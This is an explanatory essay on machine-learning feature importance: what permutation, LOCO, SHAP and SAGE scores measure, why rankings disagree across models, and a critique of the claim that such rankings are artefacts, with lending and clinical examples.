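# Feature importance and the choice of learning algorithm: why rankings differ between models, and what averages say about individuals

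## What feature importance measures, and the claim that it is an artefact

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much the model relies on each one. A bank that predicts loan defaults from 87 inputs, for example, may want to know which ten its model relies on most. Analysts use these rankings to check models for errors, to drop inputs that add nothing and to explain decisions to customers and regulators. Many people also read the rankings as findings about the world. If income comes first in a model of default, they conclude that income matters a great deal to whether people repay. That reading is disputed because two models that predict about equally well can produce different rankings from the same data.

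### The basic terms, in one lending example

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) uses records from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform that operated until the end of 2020. Each record contains features, such as the borrower's credit score, the loan amount, annual income and the purpose of the loan, and an outcome, either repayment or default. About a fifth of the borrowers defaulted.

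A model is a function that takes the features and returns a prediction, here a probability of default. A loss is a rule for grading a prediction against what happened. Default models commonly use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. When a borrower defaults, the log loss is 2.3 if the model had put the chance of default at 10%, and 0.7 if it had put it at 50%. Statisticians call the average loss over the whole population the model's risk.

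The model class is the limited set of functions that a learning algorithm can choose from. In plain logistic regression, that set contains only functions in which the log-odds of default are a weighted sum of the features. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that picks one function from the class, including its penalties, settings and random seed. The data-generating process is the real mechanism and population that produce the features and outcomes, and nobody observes it directly. It includes people losing jobs, falling ill or borrowing too much, and a lender turning some of them away before they enter the data.

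Schwartz and colleagues trained three models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. They used logistic regression, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and the Explainable Boosting Machine (which adds up one learned curve per feature). The models did almost equally well. The chance that a model rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 0.665, 0.669 and 0.674 respectively, where guessing gives 0.5. Their top five features were these:

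| Rank | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Explainable Boosting Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | credit score | credit score | loan amount |
| 2 | loan amount | loan amount | credit score |
| 3 | debt-to-income ratio | annual income | annual income |
| 4 | annual income | debt-to-income ratio | purpose: credit card |
| 5 | rents home | purpose: credit card | debt-to-income ratio |

Schwartz and colleagues call the differences minor, but the most important feature differs between columns. Each column also uses a different kind of score, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the swap at the top comes from the models or from the scoring.

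### How the common scores work

The oldest importance score comes from linear and logistic models. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, or coefficient, and a one-unit rise in the feature multiplies the odds of default by *e* raised to that weight. Raw weights depend on units, since income in dollars gets a weight a thousand times smaller than income in thousands of dollars. The analyst therefore rescales every feature to the same spread and ranks them by the absolute size of the resulting standardised coefficients.

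Decision trees have their own importance score, called impurity reduction. A tree sorts borrowers through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether income is below $40,000. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. It is zero if everyone repaid and highest if half defaulted. A feature's score is the total reduction in impurity from all the splits that use it. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, lists two faults of this score. The score favours features with many possible values over yes-or-no features, and it can rank a useless feature highly when the model has overfitted, or learned chance patterns in the training data.

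Permutation importance works on any finished model. The analyst measures the model's error on a set of loans, then shuffles one column, so that each borrower receives some other borrower's income, and measures the error again:

permutation importance of income = error with incomes shuffled − error with the data intact

Averaging the results of several shuffles reduces the effect of chance. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes accounts for 0.356 of the variance in held-out patients. Shuffling body-mass index lowers that figure by 0.176, and shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 0.088.

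Leave-one-out importance, or LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), retrains the model without the feature. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives its formula as the test error of the retrained model minus that of the full model. A model retrained without income can put more weight on loan amount or home ownership, whereas after a shuffle the original model still uses the scrambled incomes. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend a slightly modified LOCO over more elaborate scores, partly because it is easy to interpret as how much worse prediction gets without the feature.

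The most popular of the elaborate scores is the SHAP value. It borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The payoff here is the gap between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose the average predicted chance of default is 20%, the model gives one applicant 35%, and there are only two features. If the analyst reveals the credit score first, the prediction rises to 28%, and income then takes it to 35%: eight points for the score, seven for income. In the other order income takes the prediction to 24% and the credit score supplies the remaining eleven points. The SHAP value is the average over the orders, which comes to 9.5 points for the credit score and 5.5 for income. With *d* features the same average reads

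φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature *j*, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only those features to go on and the analyst averages out the rest. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software approximates the sum or, for trees, takes a shortcut.

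A SHAP value is a local attribution, which scores one feature's contribution to a single prediction. Standardised coefficients, impurity reduction, permutation importance and LOCO are all, as described here, forms of global importance, which give each feature one score for a population. Analysts convert SHAP values into a global measure by averaging their absolute values over many people, which ignores whether each contribution was positive or negative. If income raises one applicant's predicted risk by five points and lowers another's by five, its global score across the two is five, the same as if it had raised both by five. Lenders use the two kinds for different purposes. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, describe local values as a way to tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan, and compute global ones to rank features across a portfolio.

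### Thesis X

In May 2026, De Unánue and Sobrino denied in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that such rankings describe the world at all. They work at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and draw on fifteen years of applied machine learning in government. The tenth of their paper's thirteen theses concerns importance.

The paper argues that training several models on the same data is a way to investigate a system. If a random forest (an average of many decision trees) beats logistic regression, that is a sign of curved relationships or interactions between features. But the analyst always learns about the model and the system together, never about the system alone. The paper calls importance scores "the most dangerous conflation" of the two. A score shows how one algorithm distributed its predictive capacity among the variables at one moment, and a different algorithm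 gives a different ranking. The score is also an average over a population, while an official acts on a particular person. According to the paper, anyone who lets the score stand in for a decision "confuses an artifact of the measurement instrument with a property of the measured".

Two of their other theses support this claim. Thesis I describes a trained model as the best available compression of a system's exploitable regularities, given the data, the chosen features and the family of algorithms, so changing the features or the family changes the best compression. Thesis IX adds that an algorithm minimises a single loss while a public agency has several aims and a limited budget, so the ranking reflects only that loss.

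De Unánue and Sobrino limit their claims to machine learning that supports institutional decisions in government, public health, criminal justice, logistics and resource allocation. In these settings, a prediction leads to an action, and the action changes the data that the next model will learn from. They exempt scientific work in which the data distribution is stable and predictions do not feed back into it, such as protein structure prediction, astronomical classification and materials science. Thesis X does not mention feedback or stability, and the exemption does not mention importance, so it is unclear whether they would accept a ranking from an astronomer's model as a fact about stars.

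Milder versions of the view are common. The scikit-learn manual warns that permutation importance measures how much a feature matters to a particular model, not the feature's intrinsic predictive value. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote fellow statisticians as saying that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only several definitions with different trade-offs. Thesis X goes further than both, from the claim that importance is relative to a model to the claim that it is not a property of the system.

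### The argument in premises

De Unánue and Sobrino do not number their steps, but the core of the argument comes out as follows, with "the system" standing for the data-generating process:

1. Importance rankings change with the learning algorithm.
2. A property of the system would not change when someone measured it with a different instrument.
3. So an importance ranking is not a property of the system.

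The remark about averages is a separate argument. It would hold even if every algorithm produced the same ranking, because that ranking would still summarise a population, while the official is dealing with one person.

There is a good deal of evidence for the first premise, though Thesis X cites none. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. The models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. The researchers measured feature importance in all six by mean absolute SHAP, averaged over twenty retrainings. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied mainly on the destination country, while the tree models and the largest network relied mainly on quantity, price, weight and value. The average Jaccard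 similarity (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) between two models' top-five lists was 0.44, which corresponds to about three shared features. Some pairs shared all five, and at least one pair shared only one.

Often, though, changing the algorithm changes the rankings only in part. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026) covers models of a process that spins fine fibres with an electric field. All the models ranked the same feature first but differed on the features below it, and the mean rank correlation between models was 0.584 (1 means identical rankings, −1 reversed ones). In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), even language models with no training on the task shared most of their leading features with a conventional tree model of loan risk, although they weighted and ordered them differently.

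The second premise has a longer history in the philosophy of science. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traced the practice of using several methods to triangulate on one phenomenon back to Aristotle. Eronen, in *Robustness and reality*, argues that people are justified in believing a thing is real insofar as they have robust evidence for it, meaning they can detect it in a variety of independent ways. Premise 2 is the opposite inference, that disagreement between methods is a sign that the property does not exist.

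### Three reasons why rankings disagree

Whether disagreement is such a sign depends on its cause. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they changed the explanation method, the random seed or the model, which correspond roughly to three sources of disagreement.

One is that the scores measure different things. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use a single random forest to predict daily bike rentals from weather and calendar data. Permutation importance and LOCO rank its features differently, although the data and the algorithm are the same. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several notions of relevance that are all called "importance". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it would be strange for attribution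 methods that compute different quantities to agree. Premise 2 hardly applies to such cases. A tape measure and a bathroom scale give different numbers for the same person, but height and weight are both properties of that person.

Rankings can also differ because some model classes cannot represent certain patterns. Suppose debt is dangerous only for people on low incomes. A tree can represent that pattern by splitting on income and then on debt. Logistic regression cannot, unless the analyst adds a term for the combination, so it distributes importance among the features differently. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP rankings across 24 datasets, using only cases on which all five models made the same prediction. The mean rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. The models do differ here in the way premise 2 describes, but one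 of them may be unable to represent part of the pattern in the data. It is therefore unclear whether the disagreement counts against both rankings or only against the one from the narrower class.

The remaining source is data that fit several models about equally well. Two features may carry nearly the same information, as loan amount and monthly instalment do, and a model can then use either one or a mixture with almost no change in error. Statisticians call such strong correlation collinearity, and they call the set of all nearly-best models in a class the Rashomon set. Small random differences in training can then change the ranking. Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models on the same credit-card accounts with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The models separated defaulters from the rest almost equally well, and the top feature kept its place, but features in the middle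 of the ranking moved up and down. The score and the model class were the same throughout, so neither of the other explanations applies. Premise 2 leaves open whether the system has no definite ranking of those features or has one that cannot be determined from 30,000 accounts.

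## Five different meanings of an important feature

To check whether two importance scores measure the same thing, we can work out what a score of zero would mean for each. Raskutti and colleagues build their framework on this idea. For each sense in which people call a feature important, they write a null hypothesis, which in classical statistics is a precise statement that some effect is absent. A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and decisive in another, and they distinguish five: functional, marginal, conditional, risk-based and causal.

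In the formulas below, X is the feature in question, Z is all the other features together, and Y is the outcome.

### What zero importance would mean

Functional irrelevance concerns the model alone. X is functionally irrelevant if some function g of the other features gives the same prediction as the model f for every possible input:

f(x, z) = g(z) for all x and z

"Every possible input" includes combinations that no real borrower has, because the definition doesn't refer to data. Narrower versions require only that the prediction stay constant near one particular input, or that the model's slope in X be zero there.

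Marginal irrelevance concerns the population alone. Someone who learns X and nothing else knows no more about the outcome than before:

P(Y | X) = P(Y)

In other words, the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits of information that one gives about the other, is zero.

Conditional irrelevance means that X adds nothing for someone who already knows all the other features:

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z)

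Risk-based irrelevance concerns prediction error. The best-in-class risk, R, is the lowest expected error that any model in a given class can reach. X is irrelevant if that minimum is the same with and without it:

R(Z alone) − R(X and Z) = 0

This difference depends on the population, the model class and the loss, and Raskutti and colleagues include all three in the definition. A feature can be useless to every linear model but valuable to a tree, or matter under one loss but not another. The formula does not include the particular model a bank has fitted.

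Causal irrelevance means that changing X would leave the outcome as it was:

P(Y | do(X = a)) = P(Y | do(X = b)) for all values a and b

The "do" stands for an intervention that gives every borrower an income of a. The result may differ from what happens to borrowers who already earn a.

In Thesis X, De Unánue and Sobrino hold that a score describes an algorithm and not the system. This is true of functional importance, which is defined by the model alone, but the marginal, conditional and causal definitions do not refer to a model. For example, whether income carries information about default in a given population does not depend on the algorithm, although an analyst may need a model to find out. Risk-based importance is also a fact about the population, but only once someone has chosen a model class and a loss.

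### Small cases that separate the notions

Suppose X and Z are two independent fair coins, coded 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or", and Raskutti et al. and Ewald et al. both use it as a test case. The outcome is 1 in half the cases where X = 0 and in half the cases where X = 1, so X alone gives no information about the outcome. The same is true of Z. The two coins together determine the outcome, but an analyst who screened features one at a time would discard both.

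The same case shows why the risk-based definition has to specify the model class. With one coin, the best prediction is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 0.25. With both coins, a flexible model makes no errors, so each coin has a risk-based importance of 0.25. The best linear function of both coins still predicts 0.5 every time, so each coin's importance is zero in the class of linear functions.

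An exact duplicate gives the reverse pattern. Let Z be a copy of X, let both have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome equal X. Each feature predicts the outcome perfectly, so each is marginally relevant. Each is also conditionally irrelevant, because the other carries the same information. Risk-based importance is zero for both, since a model without one can use the other. Dropping both, however, would raise the expected squared error from 0 to 1.

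Functional importance in the duplicate case depends on which model the analyst has. One model might predict z and another the average of x and z. Their predictions are identical for every case that can occur, but only the second model uses X. Shuffling X adds nothing to the squared error of the first model and 0.5 to that of the second.

A model can also be the best available without using a relevant feature. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is centred on Z, and X affects only how widely it scatters. For instance, about 95% of outcomes might fall within 2 units of Z when X is low and within 20 when X is high. An insurer would want to know X, but the model with the lowest possible squared error predicts Z, so permutation importance and LOCO both give X a score of zero. X would count under a loss that evaluates the whole predicted distribution. The problem does not arise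 with a yes-or-no outcome such as default, because the probability of default fully describes the distribution.

The model class can create importance as well as hide it. In another case from Raskutti and colleagues, Z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and both X and the outcome equal the square of Z. Z determines X, so X is conditionally irrelevant. But a linear model can't square Z, so its lowest squared error is 0.089 without X and zero with it.

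A feature can also be causally relevant without being conditionally relevant. Suppose a loan's interest rate affects default only by raising the monthly instalment, and the data include the instalment. The rate is then conditionally irrelevant, even though cutting it would reduce defaults. Conversely, confounding can make a feature predict the outcome without affecting it.

### When the notions coincide

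Raskutti and colleagues also prove that conditional and risk-based irrelevance coincide if the model class contains the true distribution of the outcome given the features, both with and without X, and if only that distribution minimises the loss, as is the case for log loss.

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide for a model that reproduces the outcome exactly, provided that no feature can be computed from the others and some smoothness conditions hold. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives a similar result for noisy outcomes, using the ideal prediction function, which returns the average outcome for each combination of features. If the noise is independent of the features, or if the outcome is binary, this function does not depend on X exactly when X is conditionally irrelevant.

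Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when someone assigns the feature at random, as a bank would if it set interest rates by lottery. If X is independent of the other features, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but the example of the two coins shows that the converse is false.

Lending data rarely meet these conditions. Income, credit score and loan amount are correlated, and incomes are not randomly assigned. There is no general reason to expect the five notions to produce the same list of important features.

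### Which score measures which notion

With unlimited data and the best model in the class, LOCO, which retrains the model without the feature, equals the risk-based difference. Conditional permutation importance instead shuffles income only among borrowers who resemble each other in the remaining features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that under squared loss, with ideal models, LOCO is exactly half of conditional permutation importance, although some textbooks treat the two as incomparable. In the two-coin example, LOCO gives each coin 0.25, while shuffling one makes the perfect model wrong half the time, an error of 0.5. The coins are independent, so ordinary and conditional shuffling are the same. On the bike-rental data, the methods that estimate the risk-based difference produced similar values and rankings, although those that retrain the model were noisier.

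SHAP values are harder to place, because "averaging out" the unknown features can mean two things. In the duplicate case, suppose the model predicts z and both features equal 3 for some person, against an average of 0. If the analyst averages an unknown feature over the whole population, revealing X changes nothing, so Z gets all 3 points. If the analyst averages only over people who share the known values, revealing X first already moves the prediction to 3, so the two features split the points and get 1.5 each. The first method gives credit only to features the model uses, while the second also gives credit to features that carry information about those.

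SAGE applies the Shapley rule to the reduction in prediction error instead of to a single prediction. Its standard version also gives importance to features that are merely correlated with the ones that affect the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affected the outcome, and SAGE gave importance to both. They consider this a failure because they think a score should be zero exactly when a feature is conditionally irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. That standard suits someone who wants the shortest sufficient list of features, but it suits a doctor less well if she wants to know every biomarker associated with a disease, including those that another test could replace.

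Drawing on both papers, the common scores line up as follows:

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | marginal relevance | misses some curved relationships |
| Standardised coefficients | conditional relevance, if the linear or logistic model is correct | unstable under strong collinearity |
| LOCO | risk-based relevance | gives zero to both copies of a duplicate |
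| Conditional permutation importance | conditional relevance | requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other |
| Permutation importance | functional relevance | relies on unrealistic cases when features are correlated |
| Mean absolute SHAP, averaging over everyone | functional relevance | relies on unrealistic cases when features are correlated |
| SAGE, standard version | average usefulness across all sets of other features | credits irrelevant stand-ins |
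| Impurity reduction | no single notion | divides credit between duplicates by tie-breaking |

### Why shuffling a correlated feature can mislead

Suppose an analyst shuffles loan amounts but leaves the monthly instalments unchanged. Some borrower now has a $30,000 loan with a $40 instalment. No such loan exists, and the training data contained nothing like it, so the model has to extrapolate. Its prediction depends on how the algorithm happened to extend the function beyond the data. Permutation importance counts the resulting errors in full towards the importance of loan amount. According to Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, the danger is greatest when the model relies on interactions between features.

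Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example. Let Z be a copy of X, let the outcome be unrelated to either, and give both X and the outcome a variance of 1. The model predicts x − z. In the real data the two terms always cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the mean squared error is 1, the lowest possible. When X is shuffled, the terms no longer cancel, and the error becomes the summed variance of the outcome, the shuffled X and Z, which is 3. Permutation importance is therefore 2 even though X is unrelated to the outcome, while LOCO correctly gives zero.

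One simulation had 10,000 cases and five features, two of which were irrelevant and almost identical. An ordinary regression fitted to these data gave one of the two a coefficient of 0.36 and the other −0.36, so their contributions nearly cancelled. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in held-out data, so its accuracy would not have alerted an analyst to a problem. Permutation importance nevertheless marked both features as relevant.

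Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is a failure of estimation, not of the score. The ideal model does not use irrelevant features, so shuffling them can't affect its predictions. They argue that permutation importance detects conditional relevance, contrary to the common view that it is suited only to marginal relevance. To test this, they added an artificial feature to the bike-rental data. It correlated at 0.9 with a linear combination of the real features but contained no further information about rentals. Its permutation importance was zero, while its SAGE score was generally positive. Its LOCO score, which should be zero in theory, varied widely and was often not zero.

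The two papers partly study different things, since one analyses whatever model the analyst has and the other analyses the ideal model. In practice, the analyst has only a fitted model. The test with the artificial feature shows that several common algorithms learn to ignore a strongly correlated stand-in. But in further simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, some neural networks and nearest-neighbour models gave small positive scores to irrelevant features when correlations were high. A small permutation score for a feature with a close stand-in is therefore weak evidence that the feature matters. The test also covers only whether a score is zero. Among the features that matter, permutation importance and LOCO still produced different rankings.

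Molnar and colleagues point out that extrapolation can be useful. A bank worried about typing errors or forged applications may want to know how its model behaves on loans with impossible combinations of values, and unrestricted shuffling is the right way to test that.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used local attributions in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers. They were concerned when methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, for example when one method showed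 a past bankruptcy counting towards a loan denial and another showed it counting against denial.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to fixed models. One model was a neural network trained on seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, would give a high or low score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used what amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

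Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods go wrong in different ways. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the methods measure different things. Four of the six methods use the model's gradient, which is the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature, and these four fell into two pairs. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Gradient-times-input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

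The definitions predict that ranking features by gradient and by gradient times input can give different orders. Suppose a model computes 3 times the first feature plus the second, and a defendant has the values 0 and 5. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the first feature ranks higher. Multiplied by the inputs, they become 0 and 5, and the order reverses. The two rankings don't conflict, because the first describes how the output would change if a feature changed, and the second describes how much each feature contributes now.

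*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can reduce when they train a model. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement that comes from training does not show which quantity a user needed. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared five methods on many networks and confirmed that practitioners can't expect consistent explanations. They also found that two of the methods, KernelSHAP and LIME, could each give different results from one run to the next. Both rely on random samples, and the default settings in one popular software library drew too few for a stable result on many of the models.

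More recent papers trace the conflicts to particular choices. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes them to how a method hides features and treats interactions, and searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that a single method can give different results when the analyst changes the reference input or the way of blocking out parts of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes that, before interpreting a conflict, the analyst confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, reference input and way of filling in what is hidden.

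### Which disagreements are only apparent

Many of the reported conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Molnar and colleagues, for example, trained XGBoost on 20 random features to predict a random outcome, and with little data the model overfitted. SHAP showed that the model used the features, while permutation importance on new data showed that none of them helped it predict the outcome. Both results were correct, but someone checking how the model works needs the SHAP result, and someone studying the outcome needs the permutation result.

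Permutation importance and LOCO also conflict on the bike-rental forest, as do the two versions of SHAP on a duplicated feature and the slope-based and contribution-based rankings of a defendant's features. Better data or a better model would not resolve these conflicts, because the methods measure different quantities.

Choosing the wrong quantity can still have consequences. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to 461 breast tumours with 300 molecular features, where the task was to distinguish two tumour types. The protein beta-catenin scored highly under Integrated Gradients because the predicted probability changed steeply with it. Knockoffs test for conditional relevance by comparing each feature with a synthetic copy, and by that test beta-catenin added nothing to the other features. One microRNA showed roughly the reverse pattern. Either could be worth a laboratory experiment,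 but a biologist looking for markers with unique information would start with the wrong one if they ranked by Integrated Gradients.

Other conflicts are real. If LOCO and half the conditional permutation importance differ under squared loss, at least one estimate is inaccurate, and the same is true if two runs of KernelSHAP differ on one prediction. A difference in definitions also cannot explain the conflicting rankings in the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief, where the score stayed the same and the models changed.

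## How the limits of a model class change the ranking

The models in the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief differ in what they can represent. With real data, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between rankings comes from these limits, because small samples and correlated features also make rankings disagree. An invented example can exclude both of these other causes.

### A reversal with unlimited data

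Let X1 and X2 be independent features that each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is

Y = X1² + X2

The data are unlimited and free of noise, so every learning algorithm finds the function in its class with the lowest squared error. A feature's LOCO importance is then the increase in the class's lowest possible error when that feature is removed.

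If the model class contains every function, the best model with both features is x1² + x2, and its error is 0. Without X2, the best model predicts x1², so its error is the variance of X2, which is 1. Without X1, the best model predicts x2 + 1, because X1² averages 1, and its error is the variance of X1². The fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3, so that variance is 3 − 1² = 2. The importance of X1 is therefore 2 and that of X2 is 1.

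A linear model can use X1 only by giving it a slope. But X1² is as high at −2 as it is at 2, so a slope that helps on one side does at least as much harm on the other, and the best slope is zero. The best linear model is x2 + 1, with an error of 2, whether or not X1 is available, so X1 has an importance of 0. Without X2, the best linear model always predicts 1 and has an error of 3, so X2 still has an importance of 1.

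The last class contains the functions that never fall as either feature rises. Such a function can follow X1² where the curve climbs, but not on the negative side, where it descends. The best it can do is stay flat up to some point *a* and follow the curve from there. Under squared loss, the best height for the flat stretch is the average of X1² over the cases it covers. The flat stretch must also meet the curve at *a*, where the height is a². Let P(a) be the share of cases below *a* and h(a) the height of the bell curve at *a*. The average of X1² below *a* is then 1 − a·h(a)/P(a), so the condition is

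a² = 1 − a·h(a) / P(a)

The solution is a ≈ 0.84. There P(a) is 0.800 and h(a) is 0.280, and both sides equal 0.706. The model makes no errors above *a*. Its error below *a* is

3P(a) − (a³ + 3a)·h(a) − a⁴·P(a) = 2.40 − 0.87 − 0.40 = 1.13

where the first two terms give the contribution of X1⁴ from cases below *a*, and the last subtracts the part that the flat stretch explains. Because the features are independent, the same curve is best at every value of X2, and the full model simply adds x2 to it. Without X1 the best increasing model is again x2 + 1, with an error of 2, so X1 has an importance of 2 − 1.13 = 0.87. Without X2 the error rises by 1, as before.

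| Model class | Error with both features | Error without X1 | Error without X2 | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any function | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| never falls in either feature | 1.13 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 1 |
| linear | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

X1 is twice as important as X2 in the first row, slightly less important in the second and useless in the third. The ranking also reverses under mean absolute SHAP, so the reversal is not specific to LOCO. SHAP gives X2 a score of 0.80 in all three classes, and X1 a score of 0.97 in the unrestricted class, 0.48 in the increasing class and 0 in the linear class.

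These rankings differ because X1 supplies two units of variation, and an increasing function can capture 0.87 units of it, while a linear function can capture none. More data would not make the rankings agree, because each is already exact for its model class. One short equation describes this system completely, so the conflict is not a sign that the system lacks definite properties, contrary to what premise 2 of the argument from Thesis X would suggest.

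### Limits on depth, additivity and sparsity

Analysts often restrict a model class through ordinary software settings. In XGBoost, for example, trees have a maximum depth of six by default. Analysts can also require a feature's effect to only rise or only fall, and can limit which features interact.

The strictest limit on depth allows a tree only one split, so it can use only one feature. In the worked example, the best split on X2 is at zero and lowers the squared error by 0.64. The best split on X1 is near 1.6 or −1.6 and lowers it by 0.61, because a single split can separate only one of the two high ends of the curve from the middle. The best one-split tree ignores X1, whose importance is therefore 0. The importance of X2 is only 0.03, since a tree without X2 can split on X1 and do nearly as well. With enough depth, a tree can separate both ends and approximate any function here, and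 the scores approach 2 and 1 again.

An additive model can fit any curve to each feature but can't represent interactions between them. It can fit X1² + X2 exactly, because that is already a sum of two curves. But suppose the outcome is 2·X1·X2 + X3, where the three features are independent. In the unrestricted class, X1 and X2 each have an importance of 4 and X3 has an importance of 1. Neither X1 nor X2 alone changes the average outcome, so an additive model learns a flat curve for each, gives both an importance of 0 and ranks X3 first.

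A sparsity constraint limits the number of features a model may use. If a model for X1² + X2 may use only one feature but can have any shape, the best choice is X1, which leaves an error of 1, compared with 2 for X2. If the prediction must also never decrease as the feature increases, the best choice is X2, because the error with X1 rises to 2.13. In both cases, the unused feature has an importance of 0. Common penalties on the size of a linear model's weights have a similar but milder effect, because they shrink the weights and may set some to exactly zero.

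A ranking from a restricted class depends on how the analyst prepared the data as well as on which algorithm they ran. For example, if they add the square of X1 as a feature, the linear class gives the new column an importance of 2 and leaves X1 at 0.

### Whether the more accurate model should win

In the worked example, an analyst could easily resolve the conflict by trusting the ranking from the most accurate model, since the unrestricted model makes no errors and the other two do. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* gives some support to this approach, because it attributes false rankings to models that can't capture complex relationships and so rank influential features as unimportant. But it also points out that nobody has defined how accurate a model must be before its importance scores are meaningful.

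With real data, the models may also be too close in accuracy to choose between. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. They fitted XGBoost to 18 features twice. The only change the second time was a constraint that the predicted risk never fall as any of seven features got worse, including the tumour's stage, its grade and the presence of carcinoma in situ, a flat cancer of the bladder lining. On the measure used for the Lending Club models, where guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.718 without the constraint and 0.723 with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). When they held out whole groups of hospitals for testing, both versions scored 0.721.

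Tumour stage nevertheless had opposite effects on predicted risk in the two models. In the unconstrained model, the rank correlation between a patient's stage and the SHAP value of stage was −0.85, so a worse stage lowered the predicted risk. In the constrained model, the correlation was +0.88. The constraint also left stage, grade and carcinoma in situ with almost no influence, at median importance ranks of 17, 15 and 18 out of 18.

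The unconstrained model had learned a real pattern in the trial. The cancer returned in 45% of patients at the lowest stage, 28% at the next and 19% at the carcinoma in situ stage. The best increasing fit to a falling curve is a flat line, as it was on the negative side of X1². A constraint against the direction of the data therefore removes nearly all of a feature's importance. The other features made up for the loss.

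Abbas and colleagues prefer the constrained model. They suspect that patients with worse disease received more intensive treatment, which prevented some recurrences, and they worry that the resulting pattern would not hold in a clinic that treats patients differently. The trial data could not confirm this. If they are right, accuracy within the trial is the wrong basis for choosing between the models, because both were tested on patients treated in the same trial.

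This case is a limited example of conflicting rankings, because stage and carcinoma in situ were outside the top ten in the unconstrained model too. The constraint changed the direction of their effects more clearly than it changed the top of the list. The researchers calculated that a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, so a larger trial might have found a difference in accuracy. They also say that SHAP cannot show the reversal, which is true of the usual bar chart of absolute values, but the signed correlations they report show it clearly.

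Lenders use the same kind of constraint to ensure, for example, that a model never rates an applicant as safer because of a higher debt-to-income ratio. Such constraints help them justify their models to supervisors. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public credit datasets with three software libraries. The constraints reduced the models' ability to separate defaulters from repayers by roughly zero to 2.9%. The loss was typically under 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller ones where the constraints covered many features.

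An analyst can't tell from such a small loss of accuracy whether the constraint changed the ranking. If default already rises steadily with debt, the constraint has almost no effect on the model or the ranking. But if the constraint suppresses a real pattern and other features replace the lost information, as in the bladder trial, the ranking changes while accuracy stays about the same.

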